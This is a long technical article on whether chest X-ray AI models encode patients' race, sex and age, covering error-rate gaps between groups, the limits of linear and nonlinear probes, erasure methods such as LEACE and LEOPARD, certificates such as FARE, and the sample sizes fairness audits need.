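Groups with fewer false positives tended to have more missed disease, as expected if the models gave them lower scores overall. Among Boston patients under 40, the models wrongly flagged a median of 13 per cent of healthy X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28 per cent of those from White patients. They detected 50 per cent of the disease in Hispanic patients and 70 per cent in White patients. Comparing only false positives would make the models appear to serve Hispanic patients better.

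These gaps hardly depended on how the underlying model had learned to represent images. The typical false-positive gap within hospitals was 0.092 for the public models, 0.096 for models trained on racially balanced X-rays, and 0.093 for a network with random weights. The disease classifier on top of the random network could still have used information about race, because even an untrained network passes some on. The classifier could also have responded to differences in how ill the patients were. Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age whose X-rays were taken from the same direction, and 88 of the 117 models still had a significant gap. They did not adjust for severity of illness, and they state that a significant difference does not identify its cause.

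They suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test whether separate thresholds work. Separate thresholds for racial groups also require recording every patient's race and sorting patients by it. In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) object that models which depend on explicit group membership inherit the problems of those categories, such as fitting people of mixed race badly.

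### Whether the encoding should go at all

Many developers still treat weakening an encoding as a goal in itself. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) proposes a score of how much a method reduces demographic structure in a disease representation, and reports a 59 per cent reduction for its own method on Stanford X-rays.

Petersen and colleagues argue that a representation with no demographic information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. If the representation has the same distribution in every group, so do the predictions, and the model must diagnose disease in the same share of each group. Breast cancer is much more common in women, so a model that diagnosed it equally often in men and women would be useless.

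Suppose that 30 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B have a disease. A perfect classifier flags exactly those people, and its output therefore reveals something about group membership. If it has to flag 20 per cent of each group instead, it misses at least a third of the sick people in A and wrongly flags at least 11 per cent of the healthy people in B. In general, if π is the share of each group with the disease and e is the share of each group that the classifier gets wrong, then

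e_A + e_B ≥ |π_A − π_B|.

In the example, each group has an error of 10 per cent, and the two add up to exactly the difference in disease rates.

A weaker requirement avoids this conflict by letting the representation differ between groups overall, as long as it looks the same for sick people in both groups and for healthy people in both groups. This guarantees equal error rates, but Petersen and colleagues object that sick people in one group may be more severely ill. To make the groups look alike, the network would then have to give the same representation to a mild case in one group and a severe case in the other, and so treat similar patients differently because of their group.

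Petersen and colleagues accept that ensuring a patient's race makes no difference to her own result is a better aim than requiring predictions to be uncorrelated with race, but they doubt that anyone can test this on medical images. To test what a model would predict if a female patient were male, someone has to decide whether to change the size of her organs, the shape of her chest or how her disease appears. Such a test is even harder to define for race, because race is a social category.

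Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested the argument in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* In one non-medical dataset, with disparities that they had deliberately increased, they reduced a probe's AUROC for group membership from 0.77 to 0.52. The gap in error rates rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the model's own AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. In their X-ray experiments, the attribute was sex, and half of the women with disease were removed from the data. Taking out information about sex narrowed the error gap from 0.10 to 0.05 for fluid in the lungs and from 0.09 to 0.05 for an enlarged heart, while AUROC fell by only 0.01. However, the difference between men and women in how often a positive result was correct roughly doubled for both conditions.

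The X-ray experiments do not show the damage to error rates that the theory predicts for complete removal. Removal was far from complete, since probes still identified sex with an AUROC above 0.6. Parikh and colleagues suspect that incomplete removal also explains earlier reports of benefits, and that weakening an encoding can help where eliminating it would hurt. They recommend limiting the encoding to the minimum needed for accurate and fair prediction. They think the ordinary models in their experiments all encoded more than that. On this view, a probe score of 0.5 for race would be the wrong target for a disease model whenever disease rates really differ between groups.

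### Checking the outcomes

An auditor can check whether a model harms a group by measuring its errors in that group, without examining the model's internals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, leans towards this approach. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers how manufacturers should manage such devices and what to submit for review. According to its introduction, as reproduced by the software consultancy Innolitics, the FDA's strategies against bias include collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups. A summary on the industry site MedDeviceGuide lists measuring performance in each relevant subgroup before sale and tracking it afterwards.

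These recommendations are nonbinding, and the draft is marked "Not for Implementation." The final version is on the B-list of an FDA agenda, which is for topics the agency will get to as resources permit. Yang and colleagues, whose own models often did not stay fair at outside hospitals, noted in 2024 that the FDA did not require developers to validate a model at such hospitals. Models also change after approval, and a subgroup result from before an update may no longer hold after it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can update certain devices without a new application if the changes follow a plan that the FDA has already accepted. The agency's final guidance on such plans, from August 2025, is also nonbinding.

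Auditors can also start with the training data. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA have built a tool called G-AUDIT, which looks for attributes that a model could detect and exploit. *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the riskiest attributes in one set of medical images were the height and width of the image and the year of collection, which few auditors would have thought to train a probe for.

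Outcome audits need a lot of patients. Suppose that a model misses 20 per cent of the disease in each of two groups, and an auditor wants to know the gap to within two percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. With n diseased patients in each group, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / n).

A margin of error of two percentage points requires about 3,100 diseased patients in each group. Healthy patients don't count towards this total, because the model can't miss a disease they don't have. Even with that many patients, an observed gap of one point would be consistent with a true gap anywhere from −1 to 3 points. If the true gap is zero, the auditor would need about 8,400 diseased patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that it is smaller than two points in either direction.

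Few hospitals have that many. The Stanford collection has 65,400 patients, of whom 5 per cent are Black. Effusion, one of the most common findings, appears on a third of Black patients' scans. If the same share of Black patients have one, that makes about 1,100 people. In the Boston collection, pneumothorax appears on 3.4 per cent of images. At that rate, its roughly 9,000 Black patients would include about 300 with the condition. Even with 3,000 diseased White patients for comparison, the margin of error would be nearly five points.

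Counting images instead of patients makes the sample look larger than it is, because a model that misses a disease on one of a patient's X-rays will often miss it on the next. When Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any gap was due to chance, a test that counted images still found a "significant" false-positive gap 52 per cent of the time, compared with the expected 5 per cent for a test that counted patients. For missed disease, treating images as independent understated the size of chance differences by a factor of about 1.44. The required sample grows with the square of that factor, so an auditor with similar data would need about 6,400 images per group instead of 3,100.

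## Theory: what a failed probe can and cannot prove

Few hospitals have enough patients to rule out a small gap between racial groups by counting errors. A failed probe would be a useful shortcut if it showed that the network has no information about race, since the network could not then use race. But it is hard to infer from a failed probe that the network has no such information.

A successful probe needs no such step. Anyone who doubts the result can apply the probe's 1,025 values to new patients and check the predictions, regardless of what other probes would have done.

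Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, express this asymmetry as an inequality. They measure what a representation contains by its mutual information with the label, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of smoke and fire: seeing smoke makes you less uncertain about whether there is a fire. If half the patients in a sample are Black and half are White, the uncertainty about a patient's race is 1 bit, as for a coin toss. A probe's cross-entropy, its average surprise at the true labels, measures how much uncertainty remains when someone relies on the probe. It can be higher than necessary but never lower, so

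I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R),

where T is the label, R the representation, H(T) the uncertainty at the start and H_q(T|R) the probe's cross-entropy. A probe with a cross-entropy of 0.7 bits proves that the representation contains at least 0.3 bits about race. A probe that gives every patient a probability of 50 per cent has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, and proves that the representation contains at least 0 bits. That is true of every representation. The gap between the two sides depends on how far the probe's probabilities are from the best possible ones, which nobody knows.

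### Two units and their product

The earlier example of two units with matching or opposite signs shows how large the gap can be. It has only four cases, all equally common:

| h₁ | h₂ | Product | Group | Score of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | A | w₁ + w₂ |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | A | −(w₁ + w₂) |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | B | w₁ − w₂ |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | B | −(w₁ − w₂) |

If a = w₁ + w₂ and b = w₁ − w₂, group A's scores are a and −a, and group B's are b and −b. When a is higher than b, −a is lower than −b, so each group has the higher score in one of those two comparisons. The same is true of a against −b and −a against b. Group A therefore has the higher score in exactly half the comparisons, counting a tie as half, and the AUROC is 0.5 for every choice of weights. More patients would not change this. A probe that multiplies the two units has an AUROC of 1.0.

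Each unit averages 0 in both groups. LEACE, the erasure method that Askari and Golnari used, works by making group averages equal, so it would leave this representation unchanged.

A linear score can still differ greatly between the groups. With both weights set to 1, patients in group A score 2 or −2 and patients in group B always score 0. If a disease model used this sum as its output, with a cut-off of 1, it would flag half of group A and nobody in group B. The AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because group A's high and low scores cancel out.

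An MLP probe can easily learn an attribute stored as the product of two units, but the attribute could instead be the product of 20. Any 19 of those units would then contain no information about it. The signs of 20 units can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and a training set of 5,000 patients would cover fewer than 1 per cent of them. A probe designed to multiply all 20 units would need no training. Real networks are unlikely to store race this way, but some chest X-ray models trained on images and text show a milder version, in which linear probes fail and an MLP succeeds.

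### Total information and usable information

By the data processing inequality, a layer's output cannot contain more information about race than its input. If the layer has an inverse, meaning that someone could recompute its input from its output, the inequality also applies in reverse, so the input and output contain the same amount.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude from this that if a language model gives every sentence its own representation, the representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do, however well or badly the model works. They assumed that condition holds, and Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved it for the standard design of text model in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Their proof uses the fact that the distance between the representations of two different texts is a very smooth function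 of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen starting weights miss it with probability 1, and ordinary training does not move the weights onto it. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models without finding two texts that shared a representation, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from a model's internal numbers. Rounding those numbers can break the guarantee that different texts have different representations.

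The proof does not cover image networks. A network that turns 50,176 brightness values into 1,024 numbers by a continuous calculation must give some pairs of images the same representation. But *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes invertibility on all possible inputs from invertibility on the inputs that actually occur. The X-rays in a hospital's archive are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and nearly all of them will have a unique representation. A table listing each representation next to the patient's race would then give the correct race for nearly everyone in the archive but be useless for a new patient. Total information is therefore a poor standard for an audit, because by that standard almost any network encodes almost everything in its images.

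Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a stricter measure. They first fix a class V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the usable information from X about Y as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The first term is the lowest average surprise that predictors in V can achieve without seeing X, and the second is the lowest they can achieve with X. In the product example, the two units contain 0 bits of usable information for linear probes and 1 bit for probes that can multiply. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted coded message, which contains everything about the sender's plans, though almost none of that information is usable until somebody decodes it.

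Processing can increase usable information, so usable information does not obey the data processing inequality. For example, a layer that multiplies h₁ by h₂ creates 1 bit of usable information for linear probes, although it adds nothing to the total information. So an auditor whose linear probe fails on one layer can't assume that it would fail on the next. The rest of the network is a nonlinear predictor and may be able to use what her probe missed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total but low usable information.

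Under this definition, "the network does not encode race" has no definite meaning until someone names the class of probes.

### When a probe gives two patients the same score

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes any observer, whether a person, a model or a probe, by the pairs of inputs it cannot tell apart. These pairs define a partition, which divides all inputs into cells, and the observer responds identically to every input in the same cell.

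A probe p receives the representation φ(s) of an input s. If p gives two inputs different outputs, the model must have represented them differently. Identical outputs don't prove that the model represented the inputs identically, because p may have merged two different representations. Mahran concludes that a probe can certify that a distinction is absent only where the probe loses no information about the representation.

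Few probes meet that condition. A probe with a yes-or-no answer sorts all patients into two cells, and even one with a graded score reduces 1,024 numbers to one. An auditor who looks only at the AUROC can still miss the encoding when a probe does meet the condition. In the product example, the probe h₁ + 2h₂ gives the two cases in group A scores of 3 and −3, and the two in group B scores of 1 and −1. It merges no cases, and anyone who looked at the scores would notice the difference between the groups, but the AUROC is still 0.5.

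The result follows almost directly from the definition of merging two inputs. It concerns whether a model distinguishes two particular patients, which is a stricter standard than an audit for race requires. A network can distinguish every patient from every other without any pattern that would predict a new patient's race, so a statistical claim that race information is absent may be provable even if a probe merges some representations. Mahran also treats distinctions as all or nothing, but acknowledges that real ones are noisy and graded.

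His rule for combining observers is more practical. A new observer adds something only if it distinguishes two cases that all the existing observers treat as the same. So if a linear probe fails, an auditor would do better to try a probe that responds to products of units, or a probe on another layer, than a second probe that draws the same distinctions as the first.

### How many patients a null result needs

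Even within one class of probes, a finite test leaves some room for error. The standard error formula for an AUROC near 0.5 gives a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.06 with 200 test patients in each group, and about ±0.02 with 2,000.

With an ordinary significance test, an auditor is more likely to clear a network if she collects too little data. The test assumes that the AUROC is 0.5 and rejects this only on strong evidence, which a small study usually cannot provide. An equivalence test, like the one Askari and Golnari used, assumes instead that the AUROC lies outside some tolerated range, and the auditor has to collect enough data to reject that. She has to choose the range beforehand, or she could widen it until the network passes.

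If the true AUROC is 0.5, a researcher needs about 700 test patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance that the whole 95 per cent confidence interval falls between 0.45 and 0.55. For a range of 0.48 to 0.52, the researcher needs about 4,400 in each group.

As with the Michigan X-rays, these figures cover only the probe that she happened to train, and a shortage of training patients can hide a real encoding completely. Take the simplest linear probe, whose weights are the differences between the two groups' average representations. Each of the 1,024 averages contains some sampling error, and the errors add up. If the representation varies equally and independently in all directions, following a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, then a probe trained on N patients, half from each group, achieves a separation of about

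d² / √(d² + 4p/N),

where p is 1,024 and d is the separation that the best linear probe would achieve. Suppose the best linear probe has an AUROC of 0.65, which corresponds to a d of 0.54. A probe trained on 200 patients from each group would then reach only about 0.53. With 2,000 from each group it would reach 0.57, and with 10,000 it would reach 0.62. An auditor with 200 training and 200 test patients per group would probably report a null result for an encoding that is plainly there.

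Statistical theory can bound this kind of shortfall, but the bounds help little in practice. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in measuring usable information typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is larger for more flexible classes of probes. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) calculate that about 40,000 examples guarantee that a linear probe on 4,096 numbers has an accuracy within 0.05 of the best possible.

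Zhu and colleagues miscount the possible probes in that calculation. Each of the probe's 4,097 values can take 2³² settings, so the number of possible probes is 2³² raised to the power of 4,097, not 2³² multiplied by 4,097. With the correct count, the same bound requires about 73 million examples, so it doesn't guarantee that their recommended sample sizes are large enough. Those sizes still worked well in their experiments, which compared pairs of probes, because worst-case bounds like this one require far more examples than ordinary data do.

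### A guarantee against every linear probe

For linear probes, a mathematical proof can replace the search for a successful probe. *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced the erasure method, proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average representation is the same in every group. "Beat" here means achieving a lower average penalty, for any convex penalty. A penalty is convex if the penalty for the average of two scores is never higher than the average of their two penalties. Researchers normally train linear probes with a convex penalty.

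To see why equal averages are enough, suppose we replace each patient's score from a linear probe with the average score of that patient's group. This cannot raise the average penalty, because the penalty is convex. Since the probe is linear, a group's average score is also the score the probe gives to the group's average representation. If the groups' average representations are equal, every patient now has the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the original probe. Conversely, if the average representations differ, a small step from the constant guess in the direction of the difference lowers the usual training penalty.

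LEACE makes the group averages equal while changing the representation as little as possible. It rescales the representation so that it varies equally in all directions, removes the direction in which the group averages differ, and reverses the rescaling. For two groups, this removes one direction out of 1,024. In an experiment on a language model, LEACE removed 17 directions to equalize the averages for 18 parts of speech. An older method removed 360 and still left some of the part-of-speech information.

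This guarantee covers infinitely many probes, but only for the patients whose data were used to calculate the averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe trained on those same patients will have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because the best-fitting probe gives everyone the same score. An AUROC of 0.5 then provides no evidence about new patients. Testing that probe on other people would not help, since it would give them all the same score too. The auditor has to train a new probe on patients whose data were not used to fit the eraser.

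The difference can be large. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, suppose the best linear probe predicts race from a representation with an AUROC of 0.78. If someone fits the eraser on 2,000 patients from each group, sampling error in the averages makes it remove partly the wrong direction. The best linear probe would then still reach about 0.70 in the wider population.

Equal averages also permit more than they seem to. Say that 30 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B have a disease, and that one number in the representation takes these values:

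| | Healthy | Sick | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Group B | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

Both groups have the same average, so a linear probe trained in the usual way gives everyone the same probability. But if patients are ranked by the number itself, a random patient from group B ranks above a random patient from group A 73 per cent of the time. Anyone who knows both the number and the diagnosis can identify a patient's group without error.

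He and colleagues call this conditional leakage, and they prove that equalising the overall averages can't cure it. If the averages were equal within each diagnosis, the overall averages of the two groups would differ by

(π_A − π_B)(m_sick − m_healthy),

where π is the share of a group with the disease and m is the average representation for a diagnosis. This is zero only if the disease is equally common in both groups, or if sick and healthy patients have the same average representation. In the second case, a linear disease classifier has nothing to work with. An auditor therefore has to decide which kind of absence she wants.

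Anyone interpreting a probe's score also has to allow for what the diagnosis reveals about a patient's group. If the disease rates in two groups are 30 and 10 per cent, the diagnosis alone predicts the group with an AUROC of 0.60. No probe can exceed that figure if the representation contains no information about the group beyond what the diagnosis provides. A higher score therefore proves that the representation contains more information about the group, but a score of 0.60 or lower does not prove that it contains no more.

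The guarantee also does not cover error rates. *LEACE* describes removing gender from representations of short biographies and then predicting each person's profession. The typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised the right profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the altered representations raised the difference to 0.158, even though the guarantee still applied to the data used to fit the eraser.

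### A guarantee against every probe

A comparable guarantee is unlikely for nonlinear probes on ordinary representations. *LEACE* notes that cryptographic results imply that a representation could contain encodings no efficient test can find. Researchers have instead looked for representations simple enough to check completely.

*Provably Fair Representations* (2017) gives a bound on how differently a decision based on a representation can treat two groups. Let B be the best balanced accuracy with which any classifier can predict the group from the representation, where balanced accuracy is the average of the shares it gets right in each group. Then for any yes-or-no decision based on that representation, the shares of the two groups that receive a "yes" differ by at most 2B − 1, because the decision could itself serve as a guess about the group. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*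 (2020) defines a certificate as an upper limit on this difference over all classifiers that use the representation. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) obtains a similar limit from mutual information. But nobody can calculate B or the mutual information exactly for the output of a neural network.

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) solves this by limiting the number of values the representation can take. Its encoder assigns each person to one of a small number of cells and outputs only that cell. Any classifier, however complicated, can then only choose an answer for each cell, so an auditor can find the best classifier by counting.

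Suppose there are two cells and an auditor checks 500 patients from each group. Cell one contains 300 patients from group A and 290 from group B, and the rest fall into cell two. The best strategy is to guess A for cell one and B for cell two. This is right for 60 per cent of group A and 42 per cent of group B, so the balanced accuracy is 0.51. Guessing the other way round gives 0.49, and ignoring the cells gives 0.50.

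The shares in cell one differ by 2 percentage points in the sample, with a 95 per cent margin of about 6, so the true difference could be about 8 points. The best balanced accuracy is therefore at most about 0.54. For two cells, the best possible AUROC equals the best balanced accuracy, so this code would pass a bound of 0.55. This result covers every probe that anyone could train on the code. It also means that the rate of any yes-or-no decision based on the code can differ between the groups by at most about 8 percentage points.

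With more cells, Jovanović and colleagues calculate a confidence limit for each one and combine them, using data not used to design the cells. They tested the method on tables of personal records rather than images. One code for US income data had six cells, one of which contained everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. On a health dataset where the protected attribute was age, the certificate for another code limited the difference in the rate of positive predictions between the two age groups to 39.1 percentage points. The team then trained 24 more classifiers on that code, half of them to maximize the difference, and all stayed below the limit.

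A limit of 39 points is valid but not very reassuring, and the limits get looser as the number of cells grows. With 100 equally common cells, 500 patients from each group and no real difference between the groups, chance alone would raise the best balanced accuracy in the sample from 0.5 to 0.62. Rounding each of a disease network's 1,024 numbers to "high" or "low" would create 2¹⁰²⁴ possible cells, so nearly every patient would be alone in a cell and counting would be useless. A code with few enough cells to certify may discard much of the information a doctor needs.

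Because a disease model's final answer is only yes or no, an auditor can certify how much that answer reveals about race to someone who sees nothing else. The certificate does not cover the 1,024 numbers the model uses to compute the answer.

This certificate holds only for the attribute and population it names. In the example with 1,000 patients, cell one could contain every woman and no men without changing the race counts. If the cells partly reflect whether a patient was standing or in bed for the X-ray, cell one might contain 70 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B at another hospital. The same code would then predict race there with a balanced accuracy of 0.60.

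## Removal experiments: one probe fails and another succeeds

To remove information about race from a disease network, an engineer can alter the network's representation until a linear probe can no longer detect race. A stronger probe on the altered representation then tests whether the information is gone or just harder to find. Several teams have tried this on chest X-rays, and the stronger probe usually still found some information about race.

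### Two probes on the same erased representation

After Askari and Golnari had erased age, race and sex from their Stanford representations with LEACE, whose guarantee covers only linear probes, they trained new probes on the result, some linear and some MLPs with 256 hidden units. The AUROCs before and after erasure were:

| Model | Attribute | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Age | 0.746 → 0.442 | 0.820 → 0.561 |
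| BiomedCLIP | Race | 0.704 → 0.512 | 0.683 → 0.591 |
| BiomedCLIP | Sex | 0.893 → 0.564 | 0.914 → 0.794 |
| RAD-DINO | Age | 0.872 → 0.511 | 0.853 → 0.692 |
| RAD-DINO | Race | 0.802 → 0.541 | 0.804 → 0.666 |
| RAD-DINO | Sex | 0.998 → 0.683 | 0.998 → 0.994 |

The clearest case is sex in RAD-DINO. After LEACE, the linear probe lost most of its ability to identify a patient's sex, while the MLP still identified it almost perfectly. LEACE applies the same formula to every image without using that patient's label, so it can't have added information about sex. The MLP must have used information that was already in the original representation.

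This is possible because LEACE equalises only the groups' averages. An MLP can still learn other differences between the groups, such as the matching and opposite signs in the earlier example.

Linear erasure removed much of the race signal in RAD-DINO, even when measured with the MLP, the stronger probe. By the bell-curve arithmetic used earlier, the MLP kept about a quarter of its d² for race, compared with about three quarters for sex. An auditor who used only a linear probe and a limit of 0.55 would still have passed RAD-DINO on race, at 0.541, although an MLP could reach 0.666 on the same patients.

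The linear probe should have scored about 0.5 everywhere, but it did not for sex. Askari and Golnari suggest this may be because they fitted LEACE to single images but trained the probes on each patient's average over all their images. Equal averages over images do not guarantee equal averages over patients. Suppose one woman has three images with a value of 1 and another has a single image with a value of −3, while two men have two images each, with values of 1 and −1. The average over images is 0 for both sexes, but the average over patients is −1 for the women and 0 for the men, and a linear probe can use that difference. Averaging also reduces the variation between one person's images, which makes small differences between groups easier to detect. Fitting LEACE to the patient averages instead would show whether this mismatch explains the whole 0.683.

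The scores may also underestimate how well the probes would do on new patients, because LEACE was fitted on data that included the test patients. BiomedCLIP's score of 0.442 for age seems to be an effect of this. If the groups' averages are equal across all patients, any small difference between them in the four fifths used for training comes with an opposite difference in the fifth held out for testing. A probe that learns the difference in the training data will then do worse than guessing on the test data.

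Before erasure, the two kinds of probe agreed to within 0.02 on RAD-DINO for all three attributes. The large gap appeared only after erasure had removed exactly what a linear probe detects, so these results don't show that linear probes miss this much in ordinary networks. If developers have already used a linear method to remove an attribute, a linear probe's failure to find it is much weaker evidence that the network doesn't encode it.

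### Subtracting each group's average

In an earlier study, *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023), Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues took the failure of linear probes as proof that they had removed patients' age, sex and race from the representations of three chest X-ray models. They subtracted from each representation whatever a linear function of these attributes could predict. For one foundation model tested on Boston X-rays, the AUROC for predicting sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507, and the AUROC for identifying Black patients fell from 0.871 to 0.509. They concluded that recovering these attributes was "not possible anymore".

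Every probe in that study was linear. Weber and colleagues list the restriction to linear methods among their limitations but don't mention it in their conclusion. They also reported that age, sex and race no longer had any effect on the disease scores, with coefficients of 0 and p-values of 1, but their method guarantees this result. They applied the subtraction to the test patients too, using those patients' own attributes, so no weighted sum of the resulting numbers can correlate with the attributes in that test set. The Boston test set was small, with 257 patients, seven of them Asian.

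Kim and colleagues performed nearly the same subtraction with other models on X-rays from the same hospital, then used an MLP as the probe. It identified sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, so both attributes were still recoverable. Both scores are higher than the averages for linear probes on the unaltered representations, which were 0.94 for sex and 0.83 for race.

Part of that may come from the subtraction itself. He and colleagues point out that this kind of removal requires the protected attributes for every representation it alters. Suppose that 30 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women have a disease, and that a number is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for everyone else. The number predicts sex with an AUROC of 0.60. Subtracting each group's average turns the men's values into 0.7 and −0.3 and the women's into 0.9 and −0.1. The averages are now equal, as intended,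 but men and women no longer share any values, so the number predicts sex without error.

Real representations are less tidy, so the effect is probably smaller. A researcher could test this by assigning patients to two groups at random, subtracting the men's average from one group and the women's from the other, and checking whether an MLP can recover the random assignment. Until someone does this, the scores of 0.97 and 0.91 show that the method fails to hide the attributes, but they are weaker evidence of what the original models encoded than the LEACE results are.

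### Adversaries, projections and their successors

Language researchers had met the same problem years earlier. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) applied adversarial training to a network that judged the sentiment of tweets. A second network, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race. The race labels were guesses that an earlier project had made from location and wording. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

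The researchers then froze the first network and trained a new classifier on its representations. The classifier was right 56.0 per cent of the time, and 59.7 per cent on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without an adversary, the figure had been 64.5 per cent, so the method had removed some of the information but far from all of it.

The new classifier had the same design as the adversary and used the same data, so the adversary had not failed for lack of power. It probably failed because the network could keep moving the information to where the adversary's current weights did not detect it, whereas a classifier trained afterwards had a fixed network to search. A certificate that names a class of probes therefore also needs to state how the auditor trained them.

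Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier weighting and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries worked best for race and sentiment, reducing the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8 per cent. No setting worked best for every attribute, and none removed the information completely. Developers still use adversarial training, but a freshly trained probe has replaced the adversary's own score as the test of removal.

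*Null It Out* (2020) replaced the adversary with iterative nullspace projection. A researcher trains a linear probe, deletes the direction it uses, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats this until linear probes fail. One round is usually too few, because several directions can each carry part of the attribute. But each round discards some information, and the losses add up. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, based on the group averages, hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of the older method and disturbed the remaining information less. LEACE then supplied an exact formula for this kind of removal.

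Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, explained why a probe is a poor guide to what to delete. Suppose a representation has two numbers, the first for disease and the second for sex, and a disease classifier labels anyone with a positive first number as sick. A sick man has the values (1, 3) and a sick woman (1, −3). A probe for sex should use only the second number, but one with weights of 1 and 2 also classifies everyone correctly. Deleting that probe's direction moves the man to (−0.4, 0.2) and the woman to (2, −1). The disease classifier's output, which had not depended on sex, is now healthy for the man and still sick for the woman.

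They proved that this can happen even when the attribute's own features would allow perfect accuracy. A standard kind of linear training produces a wide margin between the groups, so it will use disease features if they help to separate the patients closest to the boundary. In their experiments on text, the damage grew with the correlation between the attribute and the task, until the main classifier did no better than chance. So a loss of accuracy after nullspace projection doesn't prove that a model was using the attribute, because the projection may have removed features the model needed for the task.

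LEACE doesn't require training a probe, but it can still remove useful information that is correlated with the concept being erased. Suppose more men than women are sick, and the representation is a single number, 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. The only linear way to equalise the averages for men and women is to replace that number with a constant, which deletes the diagnosis. A newer method, SPLINCE, keeps the protection against linear probes while preserving the covariance between the representation and the task label.

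### Erasers built for nonlinear probes

If an MLP can still recover the attribute after linear erasure, the next step is a nonlinear eraser. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear probe in nullspace projection with a small neural network and changes each representation until that network can no longer distinguish the groups. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) introduces LEOPARD, which searches for a smaller set of directions in which the groups' whole distributions match, not only their averages. In some settings, the paper's probes dropped to nearly random accuracy. The attribute was harder to recover when LEOPARD kept fewer directions.

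LEOPARD did much worse on Stanford X-rays. Parikh and colleagues tested several methods on them, with sex as the attribute:

| Method | Probe AUROC for sex |
|---|---|
| No removal | 0.961 |
| LEACE | 0.962–0.963 |
| Random nonlinear features, then LEACE | 0.831–0.905 |
| LEOPARD | 0.834–0.876 |
| Sex-blind disease score only | 0.510–0.512 |

The third method computes many random nonlinear functions of the representation and then linearly erases sex from them. Linear probes on the result scored close to chance, but nonlinear probes could still detect sex. This also affects a check by Kim and colleagues, who used similar random features to test whether their ranking of how much the disease classifiers used each attribute would survive nonlinear removal. It did, with race and sex still at the bottom. But if this approach left as much information behind in Boston as it did at Stanford, the classifiers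 may still have had access to much of what the researchers meant to remove.

Only the methods that released a disease score instead of the full representation got close to 0.5, and they left the network itself unchanged. One version, which took the patient's sex into account, also passed at first, but releasing its scores repeatedly exposed demographic information.

Newer erasers may do better. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove nonlinear traces gradually and track how much usefulness the representation loses. They report a better trade-off between erasure and usefulness than earlier methods, especially on more capable models. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes earlier nonlinear methods' guarantees as limited and proposes another replacement. LEOPARD's results are a reason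 to test both new methods on medical images before relying on them.

### Deleting numbers and cropping images

A cruder approach is to delete the numbers that reveal most about the patient. Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, tried this on BiomedCLIP, which produces 512 numbers per image, and CXR Foundation, which produces 1,376. They trained MLPs to predict age, sex, ethnicity and type of insurance, and ranked the numbers by how strongly they influenced each prediction. They then deleted up to half of the numbers, starting with the most influential, and retrained the MLPs. The AUROC for sex fell by less than 0.01, and the other predictions barely changed.

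The linear probe of Weber and colleagues predicted sex from CXR Foundation with an AUROC of 0.979. If all the numbers contributed equally and independently, deleting half of them would halve d² and lower the AUROC to about 0.925. Santos and colleagues deleted the most informative half and the AUROC fell far less, so the remaining numbers must largely duplicate the deleted ones. Disease prediction was equally unaffected, which suggests that most of what these models encode is duplicated in the same way.

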